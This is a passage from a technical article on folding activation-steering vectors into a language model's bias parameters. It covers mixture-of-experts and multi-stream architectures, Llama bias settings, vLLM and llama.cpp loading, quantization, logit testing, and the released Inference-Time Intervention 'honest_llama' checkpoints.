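where $T$ is the set of selected experts, $p_i$ are their routing weights and $m_i$ their inner activations. Every routed expert needs the bias, because otherwise the vector reaches only some tokens.

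Adding the same bias $b$ to every routed expert's output projection shifts the layer's output by $b$ times the sum of the selected experts' router weights. In Mixtral these weights sum to 1, so $b = v$ is exact whichever experts the router selects. DeepSeek-V3 normalizes them to sum to 1 and then multiplies them by 2.5, so the bias should be $v/2.5$. OLMoE computes weights for all 64 experts in a layer and keeps the eight largest without rescaling them, so their sum varies from token to token. If the sum is 0.5 for one token and 0.9 for another, dividing $v$ by the average of 0.7 gives the first token $0.71\,v$ and the second $1.29\,v$.

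If the model has a shared expert, which processes every token, adding the bias there is simpler. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes layers that combine routed and shared experts. In DeepSeek's design, the shared expert's output is added without a routing weight, so a bias of $v$ on its `down_proj` shifts the layer's output by exactly $v$ for every token. Qwen2's mixture-of-experts models instead multiply the shared expert's output by a gate between 0 and 1, computed for each token, so the shift would vary.

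An output norm after the experts rules out both methods. In the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, the code normalises the shared and routed outputs separately, adds them and normalises the sum again. The vector therefore has to be added after the last of these norms, and divided by the layer's multiplier $s$ if the hook acts after the whole layer. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) points out that Gemma also multiplies each routed expert's output by a separate learned scale. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Trinity Large also has an output norm on its expert layers.

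Another option is to tune a vector at the attention output. Attention usually has a single output projection even in a mixture-of-experts model, so the formula for dense models applies there unless the attention output has its own norm or multiplier.

Rounding can have larger effects in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones. If two experts in a later layer are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference between the hooked and folded streams can change which one the router selects.

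### Models with several residual streams

DeepSeek-V4 keeps several parallel residual streams for each token, using a design that DeepSeek introduced in *mHC* (2025). If $X$ is a matrix with one row per stream, each block updates it by

$$X' = BX + C\,F(AX).$$

$A$ combines the streams into one input for the block $F$, $C$ distributes the block's output over the streams, and $B$ mixes the old streams with each other. A bias $b$ on the block's output projection therefore shifts stream $i$ by $C_i b$. The model recomputes $C$ for each token, and its entries lie between 0 and 2, so every stream moves in the same direction but by different amounts.

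No single bias will generally match a hook that adds $v$ to every stream, since that would require all the entries of $C$ to be equal and the same for every token. Nor will it match a vector added to the combined input of the next block. If that block combines the streams with weights $A'$, the bias contributes

$$(A'C)\,b = \Big(\sum_i A'_i C_i\Big)\,b.$$

The number in brackets varies by token, and later blocks combine the streams with different weights. The bias also changes $X'$, which the model uses to compute the next set of weights.

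*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how the blocks of DeepSeek-V4-Flash divide their output among the model's four streams, each 4,096 coordinates wide. On a scale from 1 (all output to one stream) to 4 (equal shares), the average was 1.8. Within a text, about 90% of tokens had the same main target stream at a given block. A folded bias would therefore land mostly in one or two streams, and usually in the same ones. These measurements cover only each stream's share of the output, so they don't show how much the total strength of the shift would vary between tokens.

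The shift may also have little effect on some later blocks. Zhao and colleagues found that the main stream changes with depth, and that 38% of blocks read mainly from one stream and write mainly to another. In the second half of the model, the streams barely mix. Removing the mixing there raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by only 1.9%. A shift written late in the model should therefore stay mostly in the streams it entered, and blocks that read mainly from other streams would receive little of it.

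An engineer can fold a vector exactly in such a model by extracting and tuning it at the block's output, before $C$ distributes that output. In an expert layer of DeepSeek-V4, the vector can go into the shared expert's `down_proj` bias.

Raschka's *attention residuals* describes another alternative to the single stream, in which each layer takes a weighted mixture of earlier layers' outputs instead of their plain sum. A bias in one layer then reaches later layers at different strengths, so it can't reproduce a constant shift to all of them either.

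### Where to store the vector

A model can combine several of these designs, so an engineer has to follow the whole path from the projection to the stream. The table assumes that any existing bias stays in place and that, except in the last row, the hook adds $v$ to the stream.

| Architecture | Example | Where the constant goes | Amount to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm on block outputs | Gemma 2 and 3, OLMo 2 and 3 | New parameter after the output norm | $v$ |
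| Output norm, then a multiplier $s$ on the whole stream | Gemma 4 | New parameter after the last MLP output norm | $v/s$ for a hook after the layer |
| LayerNorm on block outputs or on the sum | Original transformer | The norm's own bias | $v$ |
| Multiplier $m$ on block outputs | Granite 3.1 | Output projection bias | $v/m$ |
| Parallel attention and MLP | GPT-J, Command R | Either output projection bias | $v$ |
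| Routed experts with weights summing to a constant $c$ | Mixtral ($c = 1$) | `down_proj` bias of every routed expert | $v/c$ |
| Ungated shared expert | DeepSeek-V3 | `down_proj` bias of the shared expert | $v$ |
| Several residual streams | DeepSeek-V4 | Output projection bias, only for a hook on the block's output | $v$ |

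## How do you add a bias to a model such as Llama that has none?

A bias-free model has no parameter to hold the steering vector, so the engineer has to create one and record the change in the model's configuration. With Hugging Face's `transformers` library, this takes one setting and a few lines of code. Mistakes are more likely later, when other software loads the model, splits it across several GPUs or runs it in lower precision.

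### Why Llama has no biases

Developers left biases out to make training more stable. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) credits this finding to Chowdhery and colleagues' 2022 report on Google's PaLM. The Allen Institute for AI gave the same reason when it removed every bias from its first *OLMo* (2024) models, citing PaLM and Llama as precedents. Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) paper doesn't mention biases in its list of main changes to the original transformer.

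Folding adds a constant after training has finished, so concerns about training stability do not apply. Raschka describes bias-free projections as an empirical choice rather than a mathematical requirement.

### Two settings that create seven biases per layer

The Llama code in `transformers` can already create biases, because some other models use the same code and do have them. Hugging Face's *Llama 2* documentation lists two settings, both off by default:

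| Setting | Projections that receive a bias | The one that can store a steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| `attention_bias` | `q_proj`, `k_proj`, `v_proj`, `o_proj` | `o_proj` |
| `mlp_bias` | `gate_proj`, `up_proj`, `down_proj` | `down_proj` |

*add mlp bias for llama models* (Mishra, 2024) introduced the second, newer setting in May 2024. Before then, the code built all three MLP projections without a bias, so older versions of the library cannot load a folded `down_proj` bias.

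Each setting applies to every layer, and neither can select a single projection. In Llama 3 8B, a vector in one `down_proj` bias needs 4,096 numbers, but turning on `mlp_bias` creates 32,768 in each of the 32 layers. That is about a million in total, 256 times as many as the edit needs. They take up only 2 megabytes in 16-bit precision, but every unused bias must be zero, or it will unintentionally change the model. Later fine-tuning can move these biases away from zero unless the engineer freezes them.

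A published example is honest_llama3_70B_instruct, a Llama 3 model with Inference-Time Intervention built in. Its configuration sets `attention_bias` to true and `mlp_bias` to false. This fits the method, which shifts the outputs of attention heads and so needs only `o_proj` biases. A path name in the same file indicates that the edit used 48 heads and a strength of 15. Those heads can occupy at most 48 of the model's 80 layers, so at least 32 layers need no bias. `attention_bias` still adds four bias vectors to every layer, about 1.47 million numbers in total. More than half of these numbers are in the query, key and value biases, which the edit does not use.

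### Writing the vector into the model

The procedure has six steps:

1. Turn on the setting for the chosen output projection.
2. Load the original weights with the changed configuration, so that the library creates the biases.
3. Set all the new biases to zero.
4. Copy the strength times the vector into the bias of the chosen layer.
5. Save the weights and the configuration together.
6. Reload the saved model and test it.

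The following code folds a vector `v`, taken from entry 14 of the list of hidden states, into the `down_proj` bias of `layers[13]`:

```python
config = AutoConfig.from_pretrained(original)
config.mlp_bias = True
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    original, config=config, dtype=torch.bfloat16)

with torch.no_grad():
    for layer in model.model.layers:
        for name in ["gate_proj", "up_proj", "down_proj"]:
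            getattr(layer.mlp, name).bias.zero_()
    bias = model.model.layers[13].mlp.down_proj.bias
    bias.copy_(alpha * v.float())    # multiply in 32-bit, round once

model.save_pretrained(folded)        # also saves the configuration
tokenizer.save_pretrained(folded)
```

To add an `o_proj` bias, the engineer uses the `attention_bias` setting and runs the loop over the four projections in `layer.self_attn`. If the model already has biases, the loop would erase them, so the engineer should leave it out and add the vector to the existing bias.

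If the original file has no value for a bias, `transformers` normally sets that bias to zero, so the loop is mostly a precaution. The loop is necessary if the engineer replaces a projection with a new PyTorch linear layer, because PyTorch fills new biases with small random numbers. For `gate_proj` in Llama 3 8B, these numbers would lie between −1/64 and 1/64.

#### When the vector disappears on reloading

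The configuration change is easy to forget because the edit appears to work without it. If you attach a bias directly to a projection of a loaded model, the model uses it at once, and `save_pretrained` writes it to disk with the other weights. But if the configuration still has `mlp_bias` set to false, the next program to load the saved model builds `down_proj` without a bias and has no parameter to load the saved one into.

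In that case, `transformers` prints a warning about an unused tensor (an array of stored numbers) and loads the original model, which runs normally but without steering. Someone who misses the warning could easily conclude that the vector does not work. Passing `output_loading_info=True` to `from_pretrained` returns lists of missing and unexpected tensors, both of which should be empty for a folded Llama model.

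### Loading the model in vLLM and llama.cpp

Other programs have their own Llama code, so a bias that works in `transformers` may not work in them. A program written only for Meta's official models may not support biases.

The Llama code in vLLM reads `attention_bias` and `mlp_bias` from the Hugging Face configuration. `attention_bias` adds a bias to all four attention projections, and `mlp_bias` adds one to every MLP projection, so vLLM can load a steering vector stored as a bias on either output projection. The model file should contain every bias that these settings create, including those that are all zeros, because vLLM allocates memory for each bias without initializing it.

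If the bias settings are off, vLLM can drop the steering vector without raising an error, because its Llama loader skips bias tensors that have no matching parameter. The loader does this to handle quantized checkpoints that contain extra bias tensors.

vLLM also recognises a setting called `qkv_bias`, which InternLM3 uses. With `attention_bias` on and `qkv_bias` off, it creates only the `o_proj` biases. The Llama configuration in `transformers` has no such setting, so a model meant for both programs should use the standard settings and store the extra zeros.

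#### llama.cpp

llama.cpp runs models on ordinary computers and uses its own file format, GGUF. It gained support for Llama biases in two steps. llama.cpp's *llama : support attention bias on LLaMA architecture* added the four attention biases, mainly for InternLM and for Qwen models converted to the Llama format. Scrivano and Roecker, in *llama : support small Granite models*, later added optional MLP biases because some of IBM's Granite models needed them.

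For dense Llama models, llama.cpp supports optional biases on both `o_proj` and `down_proj`. It adds each bias if the GGUF file contains the tensor, without needing a configuration flag. The file can therefore contain a single bias in one layer, with no zero-filled biases elsewhere.

This support does not cover every Llama model. In a 2025 version of the code, the Llama 4 loader does not support biases on the attention or MLP projections. The loader for mixture-of-experts models in the older Llama format supports attention biases but not expert biases.

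Unlike `transformers`, llama.cpp won't load a file with a tensor it can't place. It compares the number of tensors in the file with the number it has used, and stops if they differ. A user who had fine-tuned Llama 3.1 got the error *wrong number of tensors; expected 292, got 291*, which became the title of a Hugging Face discussion. For a folded model, an error like this may mean that the installed version of llama.cpp has no place for the new bias. The check is inconvenient, but it prevents the engineer from serving an unsteered model by mistake.

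### Layers split across several devices

Large models often don't fit on one GPU, so serving software splits individual layers. For an output projection, each of $p$ devices holds a slice $W_i$ of the weight matrix and receives the matching slice $z_i$ of the input. The devices then add up their partial results. If every device includes the bias $b$, the sum is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{p} (W_i z_i + b) \;=\; Wz + p\,b.$$

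On eight GPUs, the model would apply the steering vector at eight times its intended strength. The same file would work correctly on one GPU, so testing it there can't reveal the problem.

vLLM prevents this by adding the bias on the first device only. It also raises an error if a developer asks the layer to add a bias but not to sum the partial results. The risk is mainly in custom serving code, which should add the bias on one device or after the sum.

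### Rounding in 16-bit precision

Storing the bias in a 16-bit format rounds the vector slightly. Each coordinate changes by at most about 0.4% in bfloat16, which keeps 8 significant bits, and about 0.05% in float16, which keeps 11. These errors matter little for steering, since the steering strength is chosen much less precisely.

The folded model can also round fewer times than the hooked model. A GPU usually adds up the products in a matrix multiplication at 32-bit precision and rounds the total at the end. vLLM passes the bias into this operation, so the GPU can add it before rounding. In that case, the folded model rounds twice, once after the projection and once after adding the result to the residual stream. A hook that adds the vector afterwards adds a third rounding, so the folded model may be more accurate.

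Splitting a layer across devices changes the rounding again, because the devices add the same numbers in a different order.

### Quantized weights

Quantization compresses the large weight matrices and usually leaves the biases uncompressed. vLLM keeps the bias as a separate parameter and passes it to the matrix multiplication alongside the compressed weights. GGUF files can also keep biases at full precision. An OpenJDK bug report lists the tensors in a quantized model with a stream width of 3,584. One query bias takes up 14,336 bytes, or 32 bits per number, whereas the weight matrices use about 8.5.

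The bias and the hook are also equivalent when the weights are quantized. If $\hat W$ is the quantized matrix, both compute $\hat W z + v$. Neither will match a hook on the original model, because quantization changes the weights, so it's worth checking the steering strength again after quantizing.

An engineer can usually fold the vector into the bias before or after quantization. Folding first is slightly better for quantization methods that run sample text through the model to decide how to compress it, because the sample activations then include the vector's shift.

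The order of folding and quantizing matters more for methods that rotate the residual stream before quantizing the weights, which they do to spread out large values. A rotation matrix $Q$ changes the stream from $x$ to $Qx$, so the correct bias changes from $v$ to $Qv$. Adding the original $v$ to a rotated model would steer it in an unrelated direction. Folding first gives the correct bias if the quantization tool also rotates output biases, which the engineer should confirm.

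### Testing the folded model

The main test checks that the folded model produces the same logits as the original model with a hook. The engineer should run this test first in 32-bit arithmetic and then in the precision used for deployment.

#### In 32-bit arithmetic

The engineer first checks the edit by reloading the folded model from disk and comparing it with the original model. A hook on the original model adds the vector at every token, including the BOS token and those in the system prompt. The hook should use the bias values read back from the folded file, so that both models add the same rounded vector. The engineer then runs both models on the same texts and compares their logits at every position.

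Running this test in 32-bit arithmetic lets the engineer tell mistakes from rounding errors. The 32-bit format keeps 24 significant bits, so its rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller than bfloat16's, while a vector in the wrong layer or at the wrong strength still produces a large difference. Some GPUs speed up 32-bit multiplication by using a shorter format called TF32, which the engineer should turn off for this test.

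The engineer can judge a difference between the folded and hooked models by comparing it with the effect of steering, which is the change in logits when the hook is switched on. There is no standard threshold, but rounding is unlikely to explain a difference of more than about a thousandth of that effect. The folded model should also differ clearly from the original model without a hook. This check is important if the hook might be broken, because a model with a hook that does nothing would exactly match a folded model that has lost its bias.

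If the logits disagree, the stream just after the edited layer usually shows why. Let $\Delta$ be the folded model's stream at that point minus the original model's, with no hook. In a Llama model, $\Delta$ should equal $\alpha v$ at every token. The ratio

$$r = \frac{\Delta\cdot \alpha v}{\lVert \alpha v\rVert^2}$$

gives the strength that actually reached the stream, relative to the intended strength:

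| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| $r = 1$ and $\Delta = \alpha v$ | The edit is correct up to this layer |
| $r = 0$ | The loader dropped the bias, or the bias is in a later layer |
| $r$ equals the number of devices | Every device added the bias |
| $r$ is some other constant | The strength is wrong, or the architecture has a fixed multiplier |
| $r$ varies between tokens | An output norm or a router rescales the bias |
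| $r$ is near 1, but $\Delta$ also has other components | Some of the other new biases are not zero |

Loading an 8-billion-parameter model in 32-bit precision takes about 32 gigabytes of memory, and a 70-billion-parameter model about 280. If that is too much, the engineer can run only the layers up to the edit and compare the streams there. This would miss a stray nonzero bias in a later layer, so the engineer also needs to check that all the other new biases are zero.

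#### In deployment precision

The second run uses the same serving software, number of GPUs and quantization as the finished service. The logits will no longer match closely, so the engineer needs to know how much they vary without any edit. Running the same model at two different batch sizes gives an estimate, because the GPU may add numbers in a different order at each size. The gap between the folded and hooked models should be about as large as this variation. vLLM has a batch-invariant mode that avoids the variation in its unquantized linear layers.

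Both models should process the same fixed texts for this comparison, because if they generate their own answers, a single token changed by rounding can alter everything after it. The texts should include a system prompt and a long conversation, since a hook that accidentally skips some tokens would otherwise go unnoticed. The models should also process some of the texts one token at a time with the KV cache, as they would in use.

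If the logits match, folding has reproduced the hook, but the steering may still work poorly. For example, the test won't detect a problem if the engineer tuned the strength by steering only the answer, even though the bias also steers the prompt.

### Wrapper modules and adapter files

The engineer can wrap the output projection in a small module that runs the original layer and then adds the vector, instead of turning on a bias setting. This creates no unused biases, and it also works where `transformers` has no bias setting, such as after Gemma's output norms.

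The wrapper is custom code that anyone loading the model needs, and vLLM or llama.cpp would need its own version. The wrapper can also change parameter names in the saved file, for instance from `down_proj.weight` to `down_proj.layer.weight`, so standard loaders may no longer find the original weights. For a model that other people will download, the built-in bias is better if the architecture supports it.

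An adapter file keeps the original model unchanged and stores only the edit, which the software applies when it loads the model. The most common type, LoRA, adds $BAz$ to a projection's output, where $A$ and $B$ are two small matrices. Like any weight matrix, an ordinary LoRA adapter can't store a constant. Hugging Face's adapter library, PEFT, has an option called `lora_bias` that adds a bias $c$ as well:

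$$Wz + s\,(BAz + c)$$

If $B$ is zero and $c = \alpha v/s$, the adapter adds exactly $\alpha v$ at every token. The scaling factor $s$ comes from the adapter's configuration and is easy to overlook. Merging such an adapter into Llama still requires a bias on the projection.

An adapter for a single vector can be a few kilobytes, compared with many gigabytes for a folded checkpoint, and the engineer can remove it without loading another model. Some serving systems can choose a different adapter for each request. But some software accepts LoRA adapters without supporting biases in them, so an adapter needs the same logit test as a folded checkpoint.

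llama.cpp has a more direct alternative called a control vector. The program reads the vector from a separate file and adds it to the residual stream at the end of a layer, the same place a `down_proj` bias affects. For someone who uses only llama.cpp, this gives the same all-position edit without changing the model file.

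## What happened when Inference-Time Intervention was folded into Llama?

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), a 2023 method for making a model's answers more truthful, is the best-documented case of folding. Li and colleagues tested it with code that edits the model's activations while it runs, then derived the equivalent biases and released a Llama 2 model that contains them. The derivation is exact, but the released model applies the steering to the user's prompt as well as the answer, and the paper's truthfulness scores come from the runtime version.

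### Choosing the heads and directions

ITI steers individual attention heads. To choose which heads to steer, Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and several false answers. They joined every question to each of its answers, which gave 5,918 pairs, then ran the model on each pair and recorded every head's output at the last token.

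For each head, they then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's output whether the answer is true. LLaMA 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so this took 1,024 probes. Many did no better than guessing on held-out pairs, but the best was right 83.3% of the time. ITI ranks the heads by probe accuracy and steers only the top $K$.

An accurate probe shows that a head's output contains information about truth, but not that the model uses that information when it answers. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) showed this difference in *pyvene* with a simpler task, in which Pythia-6.9B continued sentences such as "Sarah walked because" with the right pronoun. Linear probes could read the gender with 100% accuracy from almost every layer and position they tried. Swapping part of the model's internal state between a male and a female example changed the pronoun at far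 fewer places. Probe accuracy can therefore only help shortlist heads for ITI, and whether steering them works has to be tested on the model's answers.

For each chosen head $h$, ITI computes a direction $\theta^h$ of length one, which points from the head's mean output for false answers to its mean output for true ones. Li and colleagues also tried the probe's own weights as the direction, but the line between the means raised the scores more. The edit to the head's output $a^h_t$ at token $t$ is

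$$a^h_t \leftarrow a^h_t + \alpha\,\sigma^h\theta^h,$$

where $\sigma^h$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along $\theta^h$. Because of this factor, one strength $\alpha$ can serve heads whose outputs differ in size. At $\alpha = 15$, a head with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves by 1.5, and one with a standard deviation of 0.4 moves by 6.

Li and colleagues settled on $K = 48$ and $\alpha = 15$. These settings shift each selected head by 15 standard deviations, far outside its normal range, but they affect fewer than 5% of the heads in LLaMA 7B.

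### From 48 head shifts to one bias per layer

The heads' outputs reach the residual stream through the output projection $W_O$. Its columns can be divided into blocks, one block $W^h$ for each head, so that $W_O a_t = \sum_h W^h a^h_t$. If $\mathcal{H}_\ell$ is the set of chosen heads in layer $\ell$, the steered attention block writes

$$\sum_h W^h a^h_t + \sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}_\ell} W^h\big(\alpha\,\sigma^h\theta^h\big) \;=\; W_O a_t + \alpha\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}_\ell}\sigma^h W^h\theta^h.$$

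The last term doesn't depend on the token, so it can be stored as a bias on the output projection:

$$b_O^{(\ell)} = \alpha\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}_\ell}\sigma^h W^h\theta^h$$

This is Equation 3 in the paper, apart from the notation. The folded vector is constant, as it must be, because ITI estimates $\sigma^h$, which describes how much the activations vary, before the model is used and then keeps it fixed.

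In LLaMA 7B, each $W^h$ turns a shift of 128 numbers into one of 4,096. The bias therefore has 4,096 numbers whether the layer contains one chosen head or ten. Suppose, in miniature, that two chosen heads each output a single number and the stream has two coordinates. If the head shifts are 3 and 2, and the blocks are $W^1 = (1, 2)$ and $W^2 = (-1, 1)$, the bias is

$$3\,(1,2) + 2\,(-1,1) = (3,6) + (-2,2) = (1,8).$$

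The sum no longer shows what each head contributed. An engineer with only the folded model can still change the overall strength, because the bias is proportional to $\alpha$. For example, multiplying every ITI bias by 2/3 lowers $\alpha$ from 15 to 10. To drop or add a head, the engineer needs the original directions and standard deviations.

Equation 3 also holds in Llama models with grouped-query attention, because each query head still has its own output and its own block of $W_O$.

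### What the runtime edit achieved

Li and colleagues tested ITI on Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA that other groups had fine-tuned to follow instructions. For two-fold cross-validation, they chose the heads and directions using half of TruthfulQA, tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. They used two GPT-3 models, fine-tuned to imitate human graders, to judge whether each answer was true and whether it was informative.

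| Model | True × informative | True | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.5% | 32.7% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Alpaca with ITI | 65.1% | 66.6% | 2.92 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna | 51.5% | 55.6% | 2.63 | 0 |
| Vicuna with ITI | 74.0% | 88.6% | 3.36 | 1.41 |

The first column is the main score, which is the true rate multiplied by the informative rate. The last two columns measure side effects on ordinary web text. Cross-entropy is the model's average error in predicting the next token, and KL divergence measures how much its predictions differ from the unsteered model's.

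The edit also made both models considerably worse at predicting text unrelated to the benchmark. Alpaca's cross-entropy rose by 0.36, which corresponds to a 43% increase in perplexity, and Vicuna's rose by 0.73, which roughly doubled its perplexity.

Multiplying the true rate by the informative rate keeps a model from scoring well on truth alone. The graders count "I have no comment" as true because it asserts nothing false, so a model that gave this reply to every question would have a perfect true rate but tell the user nothing. Dividing the first column by the second gives the informative rate, which fell from about 99% to 98% in Alpaca but from 93% to 84% in Vicuna. Some of Vicuna's large gain in truthfulness thus came with less informative answers. As Li and colleagues raised $\alpha$, the product first rose and then fell.

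ITI needs little data, but it isn't the strongest method when data are scarce. With only 5% of the questions, about 41, it raised the original LLaMA 7B's combined score from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting a few example questions and answers in the prompt raised the score to 49.5%, and using both methods raised it to 51.4%. ITI has the advantage of not taking up any of the prompt.

Li and colleagues also applied the TruthfulQA directions to three other question sets, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU, and found slightly higher scores. This is some evidence that ITI learns more than the style of TruthfulQA's answers.

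*The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) found much smaller gains from ITI on Llama 2 7B Chat, the model that Li and colleagues folded ITI into. Truthfulness on TruthfulQA rose from 56.4% to 57.6%, and informativeness rose from 25.6% to 27.8%. GPT-5.1 scored each answer between 0 and 1, so these percentages can't be compared directly with the 2023 ones. Still, the result is a reason not to expect ITI to double this model's score as it did Alpaca's.

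### The released models

Kenneth Li, the paper's first author, published the folded Llama 2 model on Hugging Face in 2023 as *likenneth/honest_llama2_chat_7B*. He wrote on its model card that he had "baked" the intervention into the 7B model and lacked a GPU big enough for the larger ones. The paper links to the model, but neither the card nor the paper reports test scores for it.

The files likenneth uploaded include about 13.5 gigabytes of weights and a custom copy of the Llama code. Users have to let `transformers` run that downloaded code, which is inconvenient and a security risk.

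In January 2024, the project adopted a much smaller format. The pyvene library can store an intervention separately from the model and apply it at chosen prompt positions or decoding steps. For zhengxuanzenwu's *intervenable_honest_llama2_chat_7B*, the folded biases became 14 separate vectors, one for each layer that ITI edits (layers 6, 9 to 16, 21, 26, 27, 30 and 31, counting from zero). Each vector has its own file of about 10 kilobytes, mostly its 4,096 numbers in 16-bit precision. The files total about 0.14 megabytes, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the full checkpoint.

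The pyvene version converts the biases back into a hook that adds the vectors to the output of `o_proj`. Equation 3 has already combined the heads at that point, so the hook performs the same addition as the folded model at every token it steers. But it steers only the decoding steps and skips the prompt.

In August 2024, after the release of Llama 3, Justin Ji extended the folded models to a wider range of Llama sizes, from jujipotle's *honest_llama_7B*, based on the first LLaMA, to Llama 3 70B Instruct. By then `transformers` had a setting for attention biases, so jujipotle could upload the 7B model as a standard Llama checkpoint without custom code. The sample code on its card still allows downloaded code to run, although the folder no longer contains any.

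Ji used $K = 48$ and $\alpha = 15$ for both the 7B model and jujipotle's *honest_llama2_chat_70B*, according to their model cards. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, so 48 heads are less than 1% of the total, compared with nearly 5% in LLaMA 7B. The factor $\sigma^h$ adjusts the size of each shift to the new model, but nothing adjusts the share of heads that are shifted. The cards state that the edit improves truthfulness on TruthfulQA but give no numbers.

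### Why the folded and runtime versions differ

Ji recorded his replication in `iti_replication_results.md` in the project's GitHub repository, likenneth's *honest_llama*. The announcement includes a warning that the folded models and runtime ITI are "not exactly a one-to-one comparison", because they edit activations at slightly different times. Ji suggests using the attention biases only for tokens after the prompt to get results closer to the original method.

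The difference comes from how the runtime version selects tokens. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), which uses ITI as a baseline, describes it as an edit to the head outputs at the last token position. While the model processes the prompt, the last position is the prompt's final token. During decoding with a KV cache, it is each newly generated token in turn. The project has therefore produced three versions of the edit:

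| Version | Where it adds the shift | Tokens it steers |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime ITI | Head outputs, before `o_proj` | The final prompt token and each generated token the model processes |
| Folded checkpoints | `o_proj` biases | Every token, including the whole prompt |
| pyvene version | Output of `o_proj` | Generated tokens only |

By Equation 3, it makes no difference whether the shift enters before or after `o_proj`. Only the choice of tokens separates the versions.

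Ji's suggestion brings the folded model closer to runtime ITI but leaves the first token of the answer unsteered. The model predicts that token while it processes the last token of the prompt, when the biases are still off, whereas runtime ITI does steer it. This can matter a good deal, since an answer that opens with "No" will usually continue differently from one that opens with "Yes". Matching runtime ITI requires processing all but the last prompt token without the biases, then switching them on for that token and the rest of the answer.

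The output of runtime ITI also depends on whether the software uses a KV cache. Without one, the software recomputes the whole text at every step, and if it edits only the last position, the activations at earlier answer tokens return to their unsteered values. Two implementations of "edit the last token" can therefore give different answers.

In the 2023 paper, Li and colleagues don't state which tokens they steered when they measured side effects with cross-entropy and KL divergence, and web text has no boundary between prompt and answer from which to infer this. If they steered every token, the figures of 2.92 and 0.61 also apply to an Alpaca model with folded biases. If they steered only some, the folded model could differ more from the original.

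The logit test would check Equation 3 if its hook steered every token, as the folded model does. Any difference between that hook and runtime ITI would come from steering the rest of the prompt. Comparing the TruthfulQA scores of the folded model and runtime ITI would not test the equation, because the two steer different tokens. Equal scores would not prove that the models are the same either, since different answers can earn the same grade.

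## Which tokens does a folded edit reach that a hook could skip?

A folded bias also changes the activations at tokens in system instructions and documents, which a hook could skip. How much this matters depends on how strongly those changed activations affect the answer.

### One chat request, token by token

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chat assistant, "Can I cancel a transfer?" Before the model runs, the software wraps the question in a chat template. As *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains, the template adds tokens that mark where the user's text begins and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. The number of these tokens differs between models. The table shows where three kinds of edit add the vector:

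| Part of the text | All-position edit | Response-only edit | Last-prompt-token edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS token | Yes | No | No |
| System prompt ("You answer questions for bank customers") | Yes | No | No |
| Template markers between turns | Yes | No | No |
| The user's question and any retrieved documents | Yes | No | No |
| Last prompt token, usually the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn | Yes | No | Yes |
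| Answer tokens | Yes | Yes | No |

A hook that starts after the last prompt token can't change the first word of the answer, because the model has already chosen it. That word can strongly affect the rest of the answer. In one example from *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the last prompt token of a request for drug synthesis instructions. The model began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering.

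The same problem affects methods that edit the KV cache directly. By the time the cache contains an entry for the last prompt token, the model has already computed the first answer token. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by appending a neutral token, such as a line break, to the prompt. The model then reads the edited entry while it computes the first answer token.

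### How an edited prompt affects the answer

A folded edit shifts each answer token's residual stream, and it also affects the answer by changing the prompt's cached keys and values. The new values alter what an attention head copies from the prompt, and the new keys alter how much attention each prompt token receives.

This second route can have a strong effect on its own. Belitsky and colleagues used vectors that encourage step-by-step reasoning to change the cached keys and values of a single prompt token in every layer, then let the model generate normally. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average answer across four benchmarks grew from 156 to 297 tokens, and accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, rose from 83.1% to 85.6%.

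#### The share of attention on edited tokens

The effect of the changed values is easy to estimate if the attention weights and the normalisation stay fixed. Let $E$ be the set of tokens whose streams the edit shifts by $v$. A head in the next layer computes the value of token $s$ as

$$V_s = W_V\,\frac{\gamma\odot x_s}{\rho_s},$$

where $\rho_s$ is the root mean square of the stream $x_s$ and $\gamma$ is the learned scale of the RMSNorm. The edit changes this value by $W_V(\gamma\odot v)/\rho_s$ if $s$ is in $E$ and leaves it alone otherwise. Token $t$ averages the values with its attention weights $p_{ts}$, so the head's output at $t$ changes by

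$$\sum_{s\in E} p_{ts}\,\frac{W_V(\gamma\odot v)}{\rho_s} \;\approx\; \Big(\sum_{s\in E} p_{ts}\Big)\,\frac{W_V(\gamma\odot v)}{\rho}.$$

The approximation assumes that all streams have about the same size $\rho$. The sum in brackets is the share of token $t$'s attention that falls on edited tokens, and it is the only part of the right-hand side that depends on which tokens the engineer steers.

With an all-position edit, all of a token's attention goes to edited tokens. If an answer token gives 15% of its attention to answer tokens and the rest to the prompt, a response-only edit passes on 15% of the shift that an all-position edit would. This share usually grows as the answer gets longer, so the response-only edit's effect through attention starts weak and strengthens.

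The answer token's own stream carries $v$ in both cases, so the 15% applies only to the part of the effect that comes through attention. Suppose the token's own stream contributes one unit to the behaviour, and attention contributes another when every token is steered. The all-position edit then has an effect of 2, and the response-only edit has an effect of 1.15. If attention contributes three units instead, the effects are 4 and 1.45. The ratio between the two edits depends on how much attention contributes, so no single factor can convert a response-only strength into one for a folded model.

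Zhu and Zhu derived a closely related rule and tested it in OLMo 3 7B. To replace steering at many positions with steering at one, they multiply the strength by the total attention on the many positions, divided by the attention on the one. If the many positions receive 60% of the attention and the last prompt token receives 3%, the strength has to be 20 times as high. Using 100 prompts, they compared weak steering at 128 positions with stronger steering at one. Of the strengths they tried, the one calculated from the rule gave the smallest average difference in attention output. They note that matching the attention output doesn't guarantee the best behaviour.

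#### Where the approximation fails

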